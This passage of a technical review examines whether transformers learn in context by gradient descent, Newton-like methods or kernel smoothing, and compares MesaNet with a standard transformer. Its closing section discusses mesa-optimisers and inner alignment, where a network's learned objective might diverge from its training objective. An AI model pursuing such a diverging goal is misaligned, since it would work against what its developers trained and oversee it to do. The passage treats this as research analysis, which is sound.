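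Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on 20-dimensional problems with up to 40 examples. They fitted a new read-out at every layer and found how many Newton steps, and how many gradient steps, gave errors that best matched that layer's. From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer matched roughly three more Newton steps than the layer before. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers added hundreds of steps.

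They also tested harder problems, in which the inputs' variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the rest. The transformer still matched Newton's method at 21 iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The directions changed randomly between prompts, so a fixed preconditioner like the one Ahn and colleagues found could not have solved the problem. This is strong evidence that the model was not running plain gradient descent at one step per layer.

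It is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, because BFGS, another second-order method, matched the model in a similar way. They prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but that construction uses one layer per iteration, so it is not literally what their trained model does. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the existence result to logistic regression, again without showing that training finds such weights.

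Part of the disagreement is about what counts as gradient descent. Fu and colleagues note later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimicked iterative Newton, and GD++ already corrects for curvature. Anyone who counts all such methods as gradient descent can accept Fu and colleagues' results and still claim that transformers run gradient descent. But that claim is much weaker, because it covers nearly every sensible iterative way to fit a line.

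### Does this extend to language models?

The models above were trained only on regression problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, stresses that the training distribution shapes the algorithm a model learns, so a model trained on ordinary text may well learn a different one. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that training on next-token prediction also produces a gradient-based learner inside the model, which builds a temporary linear model of each sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues were more cautious in the earlier paper, where they expected their findings "to only explain a limited part of a complex process".

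Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim about language models directly, describing in-context learning as "implicit finetuning". Their argument starts by removing the softmax from attention. The prompt's examples then contribute

Σᵢ (Vzᵢ)(Kzᵢ)ᵀq

where zᵢ is an example token and q is the query vector. The sum in front of q is a matrix, so the examples act like a change to a weight matrix. A gradient step on a linear layer changes its weights by a similar sum, with error signals in place of the values Vzᵢ. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients".

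The algebra is right, but it holds for any value matrix, including a random one. In the regression construction, the values are the errors that remain on the examples, but Dai and colleagues do not show that a language model's values are errors on anything. As von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *MesaNet*, linear attention always performs gradient descent on the loss −vᵀΦk, where Φ is the matrix being learned and k and v are a key and its value. This loss has no minimum and does not measure prediction error, so descent on it shows very little about learning.

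The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues tested GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification tasks, with at most 32 examples. They compared putting the examples in the prompt to fine-tuning the key and value matrices on them for one pass. Prompting corrected 85.6% of the test cases that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89.4% in the larger.

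These figures should be compared with prompting's accuracy on all test cases, which averaged 75.5% for the smaller model. A method unrelated to fine-tuning but equally accurate might score near that. On SST2, a set of film reviews, prompting was right on 92.7% of all cases and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected, so the overlap there provides no evidence of a shared mechanism.

Dai and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed the attention outputs. The average cosine between the changes was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, against about zero for random changes. The similarity is real but modest, and random changes are a weak baseline because any two methods that make the correct label more likely could push the outputs in somewhat similar directions. They also improved their models by adding momentum to attention, but as with YuriiFormer, that gain could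 come from the changed architecture.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses that earlier work tended to merge. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that ordinary pretraining produces weights that do this for any well-defined task. The regression studies support only the first, weaker hypothesis.

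Their first objection is that the construction by von Oswald and colleagues needs query and key matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, while those in the language model LLaMa-7B are far less sparse. This is not a strong objection, because rotating the token space, and the matrices with it, would fill the matrices with nonzero entries without changing what the layer computes.

The order of the examples is a more serious problem. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMa's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues shuffled the examples in the prompt, which rules out exact equivalence to batch gradient descent. Updating on one example at a time, as in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues, does depend on order, but LLaMa was more sensitive to order than two optimisers that update this way. LLaMa might still roughly approximate gradient descent while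 also responding to the position of each example.

Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning on four classification tasks. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in a different order than between a prompt and a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy was 36% to 49% with eight examples and 65% to 75% with 512, about what prompting achieved with a few. They suggest that a prompted model may recognise a familiar task and use what it learned in training, which would explain why a few examples are enough.

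Claim 4 is most plausible when it is about a smaller predictor held in the activations. Neither group's fine-tuning experiments test that version, because they change the language model's own weights. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate such a predictor by fine-tuning only one layer's value matrix and again found a gap, but they acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, which seems right for the language models they tested.

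Later work has proposed more algorithms without settling the question. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which allows non-linear predictors. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts that contain a model's earlier answers with scores attached. They construct attention weights that combine the answers in proportion to their scores, much as the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE does, but the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. *Learning without training* (2025) still describes implicit gradient descent as a "prominent hypothesis" and notes that studies of standard transformers have mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs.

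*From Words to Numbers* (2024) compared GPT-4 and Claude 3 with standard methods such as random forests on regression problems, and describes language models in its title as capable regressors. As with the small models, good predictions alone do not show which algorithm the models use.

### Layers that solve the regression by design

Engineers can also make the claim true by building the optimisation into the layer. MesaNet keeps the general structure of a transformer but replaces softmax attention with a layer that fits a linear map Φ from the keys to the values seen so far. Leaving out the gates that let it discount older tokens, the layer minimises

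½ Σᵢ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½ tr(ΦΛΦᵀ)

where Λ is a positive diagonal matrix that discourages large entries in Φ. Its output for a query q is

Φq = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + Λ)⁻¹q

With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 4, query 3 and Λ = 0.1, a single layer outputs (10/5.1) × 3, or about 5.88. This is close to the exact answer of 6, whereas one gradient step gave 3.

The layer avoids computing the inverse by using conjugate gradient, an iterative method for solving linear equations. With zero iterations, the layer reduces to ordinary linear attention with gates. The main models used 30 iterations, but stopping once the error was small enough cut the average to about nine with no loss of performance.

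Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues trained MesaNet, a transformer and other language models, each with a billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens. MesaNet matched the transformer's average perplexity and did better than the other models with constant memory use. On tasks that require finding information earlier in the text, it again beat those models but scored 41.8 to the transformer's 52.3. With 100 examples in the prompt, MesaNet scored 10.1 on word-unscrambling tasks and the transformer scored 7.0, but the transformer was better at translation.

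These results show that explicit in-context regression is a useful component of a language model. They do not show that softmax attention also performs this regression, and the gap in recall suggests that softmax attention provides something a fitted linear map does not. Each MesaNet layer performs regression on keys and values it has learned, rather than on the task in the prompt. Training therefore determines what problem the layer solves, although engineers specify the method for solving it.

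### What "optimiser" means in research on learned optimisation

AI safety research uses the word "optimiser" in a narrower sense. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for good parameters, but the network it produces usually is not. An image classifier, for example, generally does not perform optimisation itself.

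If training produces a network that runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and the training algorithm the base optimiser. They are concerned that the network's objective may differ from the one used in training, and call the problem of aligning the two objectives inner alignment.

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their small regression models as mesa-optimisers. The term partly fits, because there is a space of predictors and an error to reduce. But a single step involves very little search. The prediction of 3.0 in the example is also a sum of the known outputs weighted by how similar their inputs are to the query, which statisticians call kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues note this equivalence. The layer does not compare candidate predictors or even compute the error of one. A stack of layers looks more like a search, because each step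 responds to the errors left by the one before.

Even then, the objective covers only the examples in the prompt. The network fits a predictor to them and outputs its prediction, without selecting that prediction for the effects it would have. A model could run this procedure perfectly without having any goal that lasts beyond the prompt, which is the kind of goal that makes inner alignment a serious concern.

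A layerwise energy is even further from this sense of the word. It scores how tokens are arranged, for instance by how compressed they are, rather than the outputs or plans that the model might choose between. CRATE could lower its energy at every layer while only classifying photographs, which is close to Hubinger and colleagues' example of a network that does not optimise. Conversely, a language model could write out several plans, score them and pick the best, even if none of its layers lowered an energy or fitted a regression. To show that a model contains an optimiser in their sense, researchers would have to identify the candidates and their scores inside the model, and show that altering the scores changes which candidate the model chooses.
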